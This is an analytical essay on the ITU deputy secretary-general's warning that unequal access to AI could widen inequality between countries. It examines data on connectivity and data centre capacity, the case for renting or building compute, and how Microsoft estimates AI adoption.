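# The ITU deputy chief's warning of an AI "opportunity divide" between rich and poor countries

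## What Tomas Lamanauskas said in Doha, and what he meant by a divide

Tomas Lamanauskas, Deputy Secretary-General of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, told Al Jazeera in Doha, Qatar, that unequal access to artificial intelligence could become an "opportunity divide" and deepen inequality between countries. The broadcaster published the interview on 25 October 2026. Countries differ greatly in their access to AI and in the internet connections, data centres and skills it depends on, and many officials and economists worry that these differences will widen the income gap between rich and poor countries.

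### The interview and the speaker

Lamanauskas was speaking on the sidelines of the ninth World Investment Forum, held from 25 to 27 October by UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which studies trade and investment from the standpoint of developing countries. EconoTimes' short article *UN Official Warns Unequal AI Access Could Deepen Global Inequality* reports his main warning that gaps in access to AI tools, and to the infrastructure behind them, could increase global inequality.

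UNCTAD had been making a related argument about investment. Its *AI investment boom risks widening global development divide* reports that ten countries, including China, Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia and India, now receive about 75% of the foreign direct investment (money that companies put into building or buying businesses abroad) that goes to developing economies. Nearly all the least developed countries, which the UN lists as the poorest and most economically vulnerable, struggle to attract capital, while investors concentrate on AI, semiconductors, clean energy and critical minerals.

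Governments founded the ITU in 1865 to coordinate telegraph signals, and it became part of the UN system in 1949 (Fiona Alexander, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, 2026). It is best known for coordinating the use of radio spectrum and satellite orbits across borders and for setting telecommunications standards. It also runs programmes to bring telecommunications to places that lack them. Its members include 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to UNIDO's speaker profile, *Tomas Lamanauskas*.

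Most UN agencies have one elected head, but the ITU has five elected officials at the top: a Secretary-General, a deputy, and the directors of its radio, standards and development bureaux. Member states elect them every four years at the Plenipotentiary Conference, with one vote per country. The deputy helps the Secretary-General manage the organisation and coordinate its three technical sectors. Lamanauskas took up the post on 1 January 2023, according to EuroDIG's *Tomas Lamanauskas* (2024), a conference biography. He also leads the ITU's work on mobilising investment in digital infrastructure, a duty that Techritory's *Tomas Lamanauskas*, also a conference biography, mentions alongside the agency's finances. His job therefore includes finding money for networks, and he was talking to a reporter at an investment forum. This may help explain why his argument starts with infrastructure, though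 it doesn't make the argument wrong.

On 13 November 2026, less than three weeks after the interview, ITU member states, also meeting in Doha, elected Adel Darwish of Bahrain to succeed Lamanauskas as deputy. Darwish has run the ITU's regional office for the Arab States since 2020. In the third round, according to TeleSemana's *Adel Darwish es elegido secretario general adjunto de la UIT* (2026), he had 54 votes and Carlos Baigorri of Brazil had 51, and Baigorri was eliminated in third place behind a candidate from the Bahamas. Darwish then won the final round with 90 of the 177 votes, one more than a bare majority. The ITU expected its new leaders to start on 1 January 2027 unless the conference decided otherwise, so Lamanauskas's term should end at the end of December 2026.

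Other UN leaders had already given similar warnings. In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI risked producing "greater divides in income, in opportunity, in security", and greater gaps between North and South. He cited as evidence that a third of humanity remains offline while expertise and investment are concentrated in a few countries and companies, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). In an April speech published by the ITU, Lamanauskas's superior, ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin, described gaps in infrastructure, investment and capacity. She said that "infrastructure sits idle" without capacity, by which she meant skills and institutions.

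*Let's not let AI leave the world behind*, an earlier article by Lamanauskas, plays in its title on *Leave the World Behind*, a Netflix film about the collapse of the world's technology. He complained in the article that fear sells better than good news, and offered AI-driven precision farming as an example of a story that nobody films. He also cited an estimate that generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, could add up to $4.4 trillion in value to the global economy. This optimism helps explain his concern in the Doha interview. He worries about poor countries being excluded from AI because he expects it to do a great deal of good.

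### Four kinds of divide

People who write about technology and development use "divide" in several senses, often in the same paragraph, and four of those senses matter here.

- **Digital divide:** the difference between people or countries in access to the internet and digital devices, and in the ability to use them.
- **AI divide:** the difference between people or countries in access to AI tools, in their use, and in the computing power behind them.
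- **Opportunity divide:** Lamanauskas's term for what an AI divide could become, namely unequal chances to gain from AI in health, education, work and trade.
- **Socioeconomic divide:** the difference in how people actually live, in their income, wealth, health and schooling, whatever its cause.

A villager who lives beyond the reach of any mobile signal is on the losing side of the digital divide, and therefore of the AI divide, because popular AI tools run in distant data centres and reach users over the internet. A mobile mast and a cheap phone would improve her position on both.

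A clerk in a provincial tax office might have a computer and a steady connection but never have used an AI tool. Perhaps nobody has shown him one, the tools handle his language badly, or his employer forbids them. He still faces the AI divide even though the digital divide has closed for him, and another mast will not change that. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) includes a remark by Lacina Koné, who heads the intergovernmental body Smart Africa, at an ITU event in 2025. He called the AI divide fundamentally an extension of the broadband and digital divide. Koné is right about the villager, but his description fits the clerk less well, and there will be more people like the clerk as networks spread.

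How much a correct answer from an AI tool helps depends on supplies, staff, roads and electricity. For example, a nurse at a rural clinic with a connection and a good diagnostic tool enters a child's symptoms. The tool returns the right diagnosis and the right drug, but the clinic has none of the drug and no money to buy it, so the child goes home untreated. Anyone counting AI users would put this clinic on the winning side of the AI divide, even though the tool did not bring the chance of better health it was supposed to.

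An opportunity divide is a gap in people's chances, while a socioeconomic divide is a gap in results such as income. Two students may have the same chance to learn from an AI tutor and end up with very different incomes. A country may also lose chances for years before the loss shows in its income statistics. The two divides reinforce each other, since poor households can afford fewer devices and less data, which leaves them with fewer chances later.

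Some people define the digital divide more broadly. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #13 Bridging the Digital Divide Focus on the Global South* summarises a forum where speakers treated it as a gap in opportunity, not only in access. They had a fair point about why connections matter. But if the digital divide means unequal chances in life, closing it makes chances more equal by definition. That rules out asking whether it would, which is one of the most important questions about Lamanauskas's warning.

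### Between countries, within countries, and two ways to compare

His warning was about inequality between countries, meaning differences in their average incomes. This differs from inequality between rich and poor people within a country, and one can rise while the other falls.

AI could reduce inequality between rich and poor countries while increasing it within a poor one. Suppose that average income is $40,000 a year in a rich country and $4,000 in a poor one. In the poor country, a tenth of the people live in the capital and earn $13,000 each, and everyone else lives in the countryside and earns $3,000. If AI doubles incomes in the capital and changes nothing elsewhere, the poor country's average rises to $5,300. The rich country's average income is then about 7.5 times the poor country's, down from ten times. But within the poor country, people in the capital now earn almost nine times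 as much as villagers, up from a little over four times.

Whether the divide is widening can also depend on how the rates are compared. Lamanauskas said that 29% of people in developed countries use AI, compared with 16% in developing countries. The gap is 13 percentage points, and a person in a developed country is about 1.8 times as likely to use AI. If the rates rose to 39% and 24%, the gap would grow to 15 points but the ratio would fall to about 1.6, so the divide would have widened by the first measure and narrowed by the second.

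Bogdan-Martin made this sort of claim in her April speech, when she said that generative AI adoption was growing nearly twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South. If "fast" means percentage points added, the ratio between the two adoption levels may hardly be changing, because the North's level was already nearly twice the South's. If it means percentage growth, the ratio is rising, and the South is falling behind in both the ratio and the percentage-point gap.

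The choice matters for incomes too. If the rich country's $40,000 a head grows by 2% and the poor country's $4,000 by 5%, the rich country gains $800 a head and the poor one $200. The difference in dollars widens by $600 even though the poor country is growing much faster. Economists who study whether poor countries are catching up usually look at the ratio, and speak of convergence when it narrows and divergence when it widens. By that measure, the poor country is slowly converging.

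### The argument in five steps

Lamanauskas was giving an interview and did not number his points. In order, they come to this:

1. Infrastructure, meaning internet connections and data centres, is unequal between countries.
2. So the use of AI is unequal as well.
3. Using AI brings benefits, and it gives people access to jobs.
4. So people and countries without AI lose opportunities.
5. So income gaps between countries widen.

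He warned that unequal access could have this result, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will. A year in which poor countries happened to catch up would not refute it. Such a general warning also doesn't show how large the danger is. Each step in the argument can be wrong even if the others are right, so it makes sense to assess them one at a time.

The inference from infrastructure to use is weaker than it looks, partly because "infrastructure" covers both internet connections and data centres. Nobody can use an online tool without a connection, but a country with hardly any data centres can still use AI heavily by sending its requests to machines abroad. It then depends on foreign suppliers and has to pay them. Use also requires more than infrastructure. The World Bank's guidance to developing countries, as EconoTimes summarised it, lists dependable electricity and internet, locally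 relevant data, workforce skills and strong institutions, and the clerk in the tax office lacks one of the later items.

To "lose opportunities" can mean to miss a gain or to suffer a loss. A farmer without AI weather advice may harvest as much as she did last year while farmers elsewhere harvest more, which leaves her no poorer than before. If a call centre loses its foreign contracts to a firm with better software, its workers are worse off. Either can widen the income gap between countries, but missed gains can do so even while everyone gets richer, so a government would have reason to treat losses as more urgent.

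The last step requires the strongest evidence. AI would have to raise incomes proportionally more in rich countries than in poor ones, by enough to outweigh everything else that makes economies grow at different speeds. Poor countries could lose many opportunities in AI and still narrow the income gap if trade, schooling or investment in ordinary industry raised their incomes quickly enough.

The conclusion could also be true even if the argument for it fails. If people everywhere used AI equally often and equally well, but shareholders in three or four countries owned all the companies selling it, profits would flow to those countries and income gaps might widen. Guterres's remark about investment and expertise being concentrated in a few countries and companies points towards this possibility. The five steps above leave it out because every effect in them depends on who uses the tools.

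Lamanauskas supported his warning with a handful of numbers.

| Figure | What it describes | Step it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | Share of data centre capacity in poorer regions | 1 (infrastructure) |
| 2.2 billion | People who are offline | 1 (infrastructure) |
| $2.8 trillion | Investment needed to close the gap in connections | 1 (infrastructure) |
| 29% against 16% | Share of people using AI in developed and in developing countries | 2 (use) |
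| 7% | Share of African languages that AI tools or their data cover | 2 (use) |
| 90 million and 170 million | Jobs lost and jobs created | 3 and 4 (jobs and lost opportunities) |
| 40% | Share of job skills that will change | 3 and 4 (jobs and lost opportunities) |

Some of these figures resemble ones from his earlier speeches. In remarks that UNCTAD reported, he put Africa's share of the world's data capacity at less than 1%, and the investment the continent would need by 2030 to bridge its infrastructure gap at $2.6 trillion. Both numbers are close enough to the ones he gave in Doha to be confused with them, so it matters which region and kind of spending each one covers.

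The support is also uneven. Three of the seven entries concern infrastructure, where few people would dispute that a large gap exists. Two concern jobs. Lamanauskas's figures also cover skills, but none measures what AI does for patients or pupils, although better health care and schooling are a large part of the "opportunity" AI is supposed to bring. He gave no figure for the final step, from lost opportunities to wider income gaps, though Al Jazeera's article cited a UN Development Programme report that bears on it.

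## Internet access and data centres in poorer countries

Lamanauskas starts from the premise that infrastructure is unequal between countries, citing the number of people offline and Africa and Latin America's share of the world's data centre capacity. Internet access and data centre capacity are clearly very unequal, but it is hard to say how far this keeps people in poor countries from using AI. Most people who are offline already live within reach of a mobile signal, and a country can use AI that runs on computers elsewhere.

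### How many people are offline

The figure of 2.2 billion people offline comes from the ITU's annual *Facts and Figures* estimates. The edition of 17 November 2025 estimated that 6 billion people were online and 2.2 billion were offline. It was still the latest edition when Lamanauskas spoke in Doha, but the ITU replaced it nine days later. The new edition lowered the 2025 offline estimate to 2.1 billion and put the 2026 figure at 2 billion (ITU, 2026). About 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, now use the internet.

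The ITU revises its past estimates of how many people are offline, so comparisons over time are only safe within a single edition of its figures. The number offline falls by 200 million between the old figure for 2025 and the new one for 2026, but half of that fall comes from revision. The ITU had made a bigger correction a year earlier, when it cut its estimate for 2024 from 2.6 billion to 2.3 billion. That correction of 300 million was larger than the roughly 240 million people who, by its estimate, came online during 2025.

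The revisions are large because nobody counts internet users directly. The best evidence comes from household surveys, but these are expensive, relatively few countries run them, and results can take two years or more to appear. Where a country has no survey for a given year, the ITU (2025) estimates the share of people online from figures most countries have, such as mobile broadband subscriptions, the price of service and national income per head. For the current year it uses "nowcasting", which projects each country's share from its past growth and from the growth of other countries with similar levels of use. It also draws on outside surveys, including the Gallup World Poll and UNICEF's household surveys. It then averages the countries, weighting each by its population.

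The model uses income per head as an input, so a poor country without a recent survey gets a low estimate partly because it is poor. That link comes from countries that do have data, but relying on it makes the figure for any one poor country rather uncertain. Surveys also rarely include children under five, so the ITU advises caution about its total number of users, which is probably somewhat too high.

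None of this comes close to accounting for the gap between rich and poor countries. In 2026, 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, almost three times the 32% in low-income countries. The change since last year is much less certain. IEEE ComSoc's *ITU's Facts and Figures 2025 report* gives the previous edition's figure for low-income countries as 23%. A nine-point rise in one year would be extraordinary, and much of it may come from revisions to the data.

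ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) put internet use at 36% in Africa and 34% in the least developed countries. Use in the least developed countries was growing by 7.4% a year, faster than in most other groups. If the share of people online there kept growing at that rate, it would reach today's world average of 76% in about eleven years. It would take longer if the 7.4% refers to the number of users, because the population is also growing.

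### What kind of connection, and at what price

5G, the newest generation of mobile network in wide use, covers 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. This is the widest gap in the ITU's figures, but probably the least important for AI at the moment, because a typed chatbot question and its answer are only a few kilobytes of text, which a 3G network, two generations older, can carry easily.

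The amount of data people use may matter more. The average mobile broadband subscription carries 20 GB a month in high-income countries and 3.4 GB in low-income countries. The ratio is about six to one, down from nearly eight to one in the previous edition, though the ITU warns that its models predict traffic less well than other things. A month of text exchanges with a chatbot would use far less than 3.4 GB, but video lessons, at 0.7 GB an hour, would use it up in about five hours.

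People also use little data because it costs them a lot. The ITU tracks the price in each country of the cheapest mobile plan that offers at least 5 GB of data a month on 3G or better. In the median least developed country, this plan costs 6.1% of average income, while the usual target is 2% and the world median is 1.2%. Averages include the well-off, so poorer people would have to spend a larger share of their income. If the average income is $100 a month, the plan costs $6.10, which is about 15% of the income of a farmer who earns $40. She would also need a phone, and in low-income countries 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind.

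In 2026 the median price met the 2% target for the first time in both the landlocked developing countries and the small island developing states.

### Covered but offline

Most people who are offline live within reach of a mobile network. The ITU estimates that 97% of the world's people are covered by at least a 3G network and 76% are online. Even if everyone without coverage is offline, that leaves 21% of the world's people, or about 1.75 billion, who have coverage but don't use the internet. They make up at least seven in eight of those offline. At most 250 million people are offline because they have no network.

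Africa has far more people offline, but almost the same proportion of them have coverage. The Nigerian news site Techeconomy reports that 9% of Africans lack coverage, while 64% have it but don't use mobile internet. By those figures, 64 of every 73 Africans without mobile internet have coverage, or about seven in eight.

These numbers probably overstate coverage somewhat. The ITU counts people as covered if they live within range of a signal, and its information comes from operators, regulators and ministries. A signal that reaches a village on a map may be too weak indoors, and masts can stop working in a power cut. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, only about three people in ten have electricity, so even charging a phone can be difficult. But such errors would have to be very common for missing networks to be the main reason people are offline.

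Many of the 1.75 billion can't afford to get online. Techeconomy reports that access can cost more than a quarter of the average income in some poor countries. Some people have no device, or can't read well enough to use one. Others see no reason to pay for a service that offers little in their language or little relevant to their work. Competition between networks may bring prices down, and AI might help with some of the other problems. A spoken assistant in a farmer's own language could give her a reason to go online and reduce how much she has to read, which would narrow the digital divide.

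Lamanauskas was right that internet use is very unequal between countries, but a lack of networks accounts for only a small part of that inequality. The infrastructure already reaches most of the 2.2 billion people he included in an "infrastructure divide".

### When one divide narrows and the other widens

The digital divide should keep narrowing. Internet use in high-income countries is already 93% and can't rise much further, so nearly any growth in poor countries reduces the gap in both percentage points and ratio. The AI divide won't necessarily narrow too. The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa’s digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* reports that Obinna Isiadinso, who leads data centre investment at the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank arm that invests in private companies, has argued that Africa has moved from a "connectivity gap" to a "compute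 gap". He means that the main constraint is now a shortage of places to process data, rather than the ability to move it.

If he is right and AI use is also spreading faster in rich countries, there are at least two possible explanations. One is that AI is new, and new technology usually reaches people with good connections, money and training first. In that case, the AI divide may narrow later, as the digital divide has. The other is that internet access is no longer what holds poor countries back. AI use would then stay low there even after nearly everyone is online, because of other obstacles such as skills, language, price or the lack of local computing.

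Comparing AI use among people with equally good connections could help distinguish these two explanations. If a clerk in Malawi who has had broadband for five years uses AI about as much as a Danish clerk with the same job and connection, poor countries mainly need more time and more broadband. If the Malawian clerk uses it far less, Lacina Koné's description of the AI divide as an extension of the digital divide leaves out most of the causes. Global averages can't show which explanation is right because they combine people who have good connections with people who have none.

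### Looking for the source of the 3.3%

Grenada Chronicle's *AI’s ‘opportunity divide’ could deepen global inequality, UN official warns* (2026), a reprint of the Al Jazeera interview, gives Lamanauskas's other infrastructure figure in full: Africa and Latin America together account for 3.3% of global data centre capacity. The article gives no source or year for the figure. Several published estimates are close, but none of those below matches exactly, so the figure's origin is unclear.

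Analysts usually measure a data centre's capacity by the electrical power it can supply to its computers, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). *Data Centres* (2026), by the property consultancy Knight Frank, puts the world's live capacity in 2025 at 59,962 MW, including 410 MW in Africa and 866 MW in South America, together 2.1% of the total. If the South America figure excludes Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean, as the name suggests, those places would need about 700 MW to raise the combined share to 3.3%.

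The International Data Center Authority (IDCA), an industry body, puts the electricity used by data centres worldwide at 67.7 GW in its *Global Data Center Report (2026)*, including the small server rooms that ordinary companies run. Africa uses 0.52 GW and the Americas 31.2 GW, of which the United States uses 29.2 GW. Africa and the Americas outside the United States therefore account for 3.7% of the world total. That figure includes Canada, so the share of Africa and Latin America must be lower.

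The closest match is a narrower estimate in Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*, that Africa and Latin America together have 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the 3.3% is a more exact version of that estimate, Lamanauskas or the reporter described it too broadly, since ordinary data centres also store e-mail, bank records and films. But the 3.3% could just as well be a count of all data centres, because it falls between Knight Frank's 2.1% and the 3.7% ceiling from IDCA's figures.

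| Estimate | What it counts | Africa | Africa and Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamanauskas | Data centre capacity, year not stated | Not stated | 3.3% |
| Knight Frank | Live capacity, 2025 | 0.7% | 2.1% (South America only) |
| IDCA | Electricity use, 2026 | 0.8% | Under 3.7% |
| Brookings | AI computing capacity | Not stated | 3% |

Estimates of the world total vary even more than these shares. Real Asset Insight's *Land markets split as data centres hit $270bn and industrial investment weakens* (2026) cites an estimate of about 103 GW by JLL, another property firm, which is some 70% more than Knight Frank's. A precise percentage like 3.3% therefore means little without its source, though the share is only a few per cent by any of these counts.

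Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people and Latin America about 8%, so together they have more than a quarter. If the 3.3% figure for their share of data centre capacity is right, the rest of the world has about eleven times as much capacity per person. Population is a demanding standard, however, because companies build data centres where customers pay for computing, and poor regions have a small share of most things that businesses buy.

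In October 2025 Lamanauskas had said that Africa alone held less than 1% (reported in UNCTAD's *From divides to dialogue*, 2025). This fits both estimates for Africa in the table and the 0.6% that the Africa Data Centres Association published in 2026 (reported in Mzekandaba, *Africa’s data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push*, 2026). It is also consistent with the combined 3.3% for Africa and Latin America, but the two regions' shares differ widely. If Africa has about 0.7%, Latin America has the other 2.6% with fewer than half as many people, which would be roughly nine times as much capacity per head.

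Johannesburg has about half of Africa's data centre capacity, with 207 MW of Knight Frank's 410 MW total for the continent. Cairo has 13 MW. Ashburn, Virginia, at the centre of the largest cluster of data centres in the United States, has 5,389 MW, more than four times as much as Africa and South America combined.

### Fast growth from a small base

IANS's *Emerging market data centre pipeline doubles current global capacity* (2026) reports that planned data centres in emerging markets add up to nearly twice the capacity now operating worldwide. However, companies announce many projects that they never build, and "emerging markets" is a broad category. IFC's *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* includes China in it, and finds that most of the new data centres have been built in Asia, led by China, Malaysia and Indonesia. Brazil and Mexico have become regional hubs. Projects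 in Sub-Saharan Africa have been only sporadic, although South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria are attracting some.

The property firm CBRE found that Latin America's four main markets, São Paulo, Querétaro, Santiago and Bogotá, were adding data centre capacity at a higher rate than anywhere else, according to W.Media's *Latin America is growing data center capacity faster than any other region* (2026). But growth in poorer regions may barely change their share of world capacity. Knight Frank expects capacity to rise by 86% in Africa, 53% in South America and 55% worldwide between 2025 and 2027, which would take the two regions' combined share from 2.1% to 2.2%. Africa's own share would rise slightly, but it would add only about 350 MW of the 33,000 MW added worldwide.

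Foreign investment follows a similar pattern. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) looked at announced greenfield projects, in which a company builds something new abroad, in five "strategic" fields: AI infrastructure, semiconductors, critical minerals, advanced technologies and energy transition technologies. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries received about 10% of this investment by value between 2020 and 2025, compared with 22% in all other industries. The three largest recipients took half. These figures don't separate data centres from other projects.

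### Where AI computing is, and who runs it

AI requires more specialised machines than most other computing. A server that hosts a ministry's website is little use for a large model, which needs many expensive processors that can do huge numbers of multiplications at once. This equipment is distributed even more unevenly around the world than data centres in general.

Only 33 countries have computing within their borders that is suited to running AI models, and 24 have the kind suited to training them, according to a speech published by the ITU. The speaker also said that the Global South has half of the world's internet users but less than 10% of its data centre capacity. The data centre figure almost certainly excludes China, which alone has 8.5 GW, or 12.6% of the world total, by IDCA's estimate. The South's share therefore depends a good deal on whether China is counted as part of it.

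Ownership of AI data centres is more concentrated than their location. University of Oxford researchers counted 32 countries with the most powerful kind of AI data centre, the NZ Herald reported. Companies from the United States and China run more than 90% of the data centres that outside customers rely on for AI. A data centre in Brazil or Malaysia may therefore count towards its host country's capacity while a company in Seattle or Hangzhou decides who can use it and at what price. Lamanauskas's 3.3% figure covers only where data centres are located. The share of computing that companies and governments in Africa and Latin America control is probably lower.

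### Training a model and running one

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of processors working together for weeks or months. The owner can then copy the resulting file to another continent within hours.

Running a trained model to answer a user's question is called inference. One answer takes a few processors a few seconds, but a popular service has to produce many millions of answers a day. The machines compute each answer when the user asks, so the user needs a working connection to them.

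An AI model has to be trained and then run on computers, but both can happen outside the country where it is used. A teacher in Bolivia can use a model that a company trained in Texas and runs in Virginia. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so even most rich countries rely on models that others have trained. For most governments, the practical question is whether they need computers in their own country to run models.

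There is some evidence that people can use AI heavily wherever the computers that run it are located. In mid-2025 more than 40% of the traffic to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, came from middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam led this group, though none of them is a leading owner of AI computing. But about three-quarters of the world's people live in middle-income countries, so their share of traffic is well below their share of population, and several of these countries have sizeable data centre industries. The figure is also weak evidence about the poorest countries, where most people are offline.

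### The case for renting

A country that builds a data centre pays for the building, cooling and processors even if nobody uses them, whereas one that rents computing abroad pays only for what it uses. Underuse is already common in Africa. Techeconomy reports that customers fully use only about a third of built capacity outside South Africa, while in South Africa 74% is fitted out and in use. Operators say they are building for demand ten to twenty years ahead, which may be sensible for a building, but AI processors fall behind newer ones within a few years.

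Suppose that a local data centre costs $9 million a year to own and run and can supply 3 million hours of processor time. To cover its costs, it has to charge $3 an hour if customers use all of those hours, but $9 if they use only a third. A foreign company with the same costs and 90% use can charge $3.33. It also buys processors by the tens of thousands, so it can probably get a better price for them. A ministry of health that insists on using the local data centre would get about a third as much AI for its money.

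Electricity is the other large obstacle. *Power eclipses fibre in AI data centre race* (Malinga, 2026) reports that the research firm DC Byte found access to power has replaced fibre connections as the most important factor in where companies build data centres. To host one, a poor country with a weak grid would have to divert electricity from other users or generate more. A home with lights, a fan and a small refrigerator might use 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 100 watts. A 100 MW data centre running at full load draws as much power as a million such homes.

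Rich countries have run into the same limit. Data centres use more than 9% of Singapore's electricity, and IDCA notes that building across the border, in Johor in Malaysia and on the Indonesian island of Batam, has eased the strain. Singapore gets part of its computing from its neighbours even though it is not on the losing side of the AI divide. However, it can pay its bills more easily than Chad and has more influence over the companies it deals with.

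### The case for local capacity

The most familiar argument for having computers nearby is that it reduces delay. GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide*, a blog post from the mobile operators' trade association, says that much of Africa's data has to travel to Europe or North America for processing, and TechAfrica News (2026) says that AI's sensitivity to delay is making this increasingly inefficient. For chatbots the problem seems small. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a computer 10,000 kilometres away takes a tenth of a second, plus some time in routers. A user who waits five seconds for the model to write its reply won't notice. The delay is more serious in a spoken conversation, where pauses sound awkward, and worse still for software that steers a machine. Relying on distant computers is also a problem when a damaged undersea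 cable slows or cuts the connection.

Foreign-currency bills are a better reason to worry. A hospital that pays an American company $1,000 a month has to find dollars. If its country's currency loses a third of its value against the dollar, the bill rises by half in local money while the hospital's budget stays the same. Local computing only partly protects against this. The owner pays staff, and usually electricity, in local money, but needs dollars to import the processors and later to replace them.

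A third argument for local data centres is that data held abroad falls under foreign law. A separate Techeconomy article cites the CLOUD Act, a US statute that lets American authorities compel companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if they store it in another country. So a government that moves its citizens' medical records from Virginia to a data centre in Lagos gains little protection from American courts if an American company runs the Lagos site. It would need an operator outside US jurisdiction, which many who argue for local data centres overlook.

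Renting computing power from abroad also leaves a country dependent on its supplier. The World Economic Forum's *How shared digital infrastructure can bridge the gap in Africa* (2025) warns that "nations without compute power will be nations without control". A foreign supplier can raise its prices or leave the market, and its government can order it to stop serving a country. This would be very disruptive if clinics and tax offices relied on the service. A country with its own machines could keep some of the service running with an open-weight model, which it can download and run without the developer's permission. It would still depend on the few foreign companies that make advanced processors, but a dispute with them would not stop the processors it already had, whereas a rented service can be cut off the same day.

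These arguments are strongest for services that must not fail and records that must stay private, and they don't require every country to build enough capacity for all its needs. Most uses of AI involve neither. A data centre in Virginia can process a student's essay or a shopkeeper's advertisement without much harm. A small, poor country could reasonably rent most of its computing, from more than one supplier if possible, and keep a modest amount at home, under its own control, for uses such as health records and emergency services. If it wants a model that handles its own languages well, it can rent machines for a few weeks to train or adapt one, then keep the model.

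Countries could also share data centres. UNCTAD's Secretary-General, Rebeca Grynspan, said in October 2025 that the infrastructure AI needs perhaps can't be reproduced in every country. UNCTAD has proposed a shared global facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments pay for together, and the World Economic Forum makes a similar case for regional projects in Africa. Sharing would help with underuse, since ten countries are more likely to keep a data centre busy than one. It would do less to give countries control, because a country that sends its records to a neighbour has to trust the neighbour's courts, power grid and future governments.

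## Who uses AI, how the gap is measured, and the part language plays

The second step in Lamanauskas's argument is that people in poorer countries use AI less than people in richer ones. This is almost certainly true, but nobody knows how large the gap is. His figures come from Microsoft, which estimates AI use from records that Windows computers send it, and they probably understate use in China by a wide margin. Since early 2025 the gap has grown in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups' rates of use has barely changed. Language may account for some of the gap, though the evidence for this is weaker than Microsoft suggests.

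### The source of the 29% and 16%

Microsoft published its report on AI adoption in the second quarter of 2026 on 21 September, about five weeks before the interview. The report covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026), a summary by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์, gives the figures that Lamanauskas rounded. During the quarter, 28.8% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used a generative AI product, compared with 16.2% in the Global South and 18.8% worldwide.

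The Thai summary describes the North as wealthy industrial countries such as the United States, South Korea, Japan, Israel and New Zealand, and the South as developing countries in most of Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia. This leaves unclear where Singapore and the Gulf states belong. They are rich, but the UN often groups them with developing countries, and some of them have the highest adoption rates in the world: 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore and 43.5% in Qatar.

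Whether Microsoft counts Singapore and the six Gulf monarchies in the North or the South matters less than their rates suggest. The world figure of 18.8% lies about a fifth of the way from the South's 16.2% to the North's 28.8%, so the North must have about a fifth of the world's working-age people, or roughly 1.1 billion. Those seven countries together have about 50 million. If Microsoft counts them in the South, moving them to the North would widen the gap by slightly less than one percentage point.

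The same arithmetic puts China in the South. China has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, too many for it to be in the North with the United States, Europe and Japan. The South's 16.2% therefore depends heavily on how well Microsoft measures AI use in China.

### How Microsoft estimates AI use

No organisation surveys people in 147 economies about AI. Microsoft uses telemetry, the records of activity that Windows computers and tablets send to the company unless their owners opt out. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how Microsoft's researchers turn these records into an adoption rate:

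1. They find the share of Windows users who visit any of 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's own Copilot and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.
2. Where unusually few people share their records, they mix the country's figure with the world average. If the sharing rate is half the average rate, the country's own figure and the world average count equally.
3. They multiply the result by the share of working-age people who have a computer or tablet, which they estimate from the number of active Windows devices and Windows' share of the market.
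4. They add AI use on phones, assuming that people split it between phones and computers as they do the rest of their web browsing.
5. They subtract an estimate of the people who use AI on both, who would otherwise count twice.

Suppose 40% of a country's Windows users visit an AI tool and 30% of its working-age people have a computer. Then 12% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones carry 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers, the method's estimate of AI use on phones is 18%. The two add up to 30%. Subtracting the estimated overlap of about 2 points (12% of 18%) gives an adoption rate of 28%.

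That overlap is calculated as if people who use AI on a computer were no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone, but they surely are. If all of them also used it on a phone, the correct figure would be 18% rather than 28%. Misra and colleagues accept that this assumption raises their estimates and expect the effect to be slight, but in this example it could be as much as ten percentage points.

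Microsoft counts someone as an AI user after a single visit to one of the 19 tools, but leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity a month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that this threshold applies to all the activity Microsoft observes, so it excludes people who hardly use their computers but keeps occasional AI users. AIport's *AI Diffusion or AI Visibility*, a critique of the method, instead takes the threshold to mean 90 minutes spent with AI.

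### Where the estimates are weakest

The method is least reliable in the poorest countries. Misra and colleagues rescale their figures for computer ownership so that the country with the fewest computers per person gets a value of 10%, whatever its actual figure. They added this floor because estimates for such countries would otherwise look unrealistically low. If only 3% of working-age people there have a computer, the floor more than triples the estimate of AI use on computers. The phone estimate rises too, because the researchers derive it from the computer estimate. Since most people in poor countries go online by phone, the final figure might still be about right, but only by luck.

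In parts of Europe, most Windows users refuse to share their records. Mixing in the world average lowers the estimates for countries with above-average AI use, which include most of Europe. AIport correctly objects that this practice flattens regional differences. The floor for poor countries also flattens them by raising the lowest estimates, so both adjustments tend to make the AI divide look narrower than it is.

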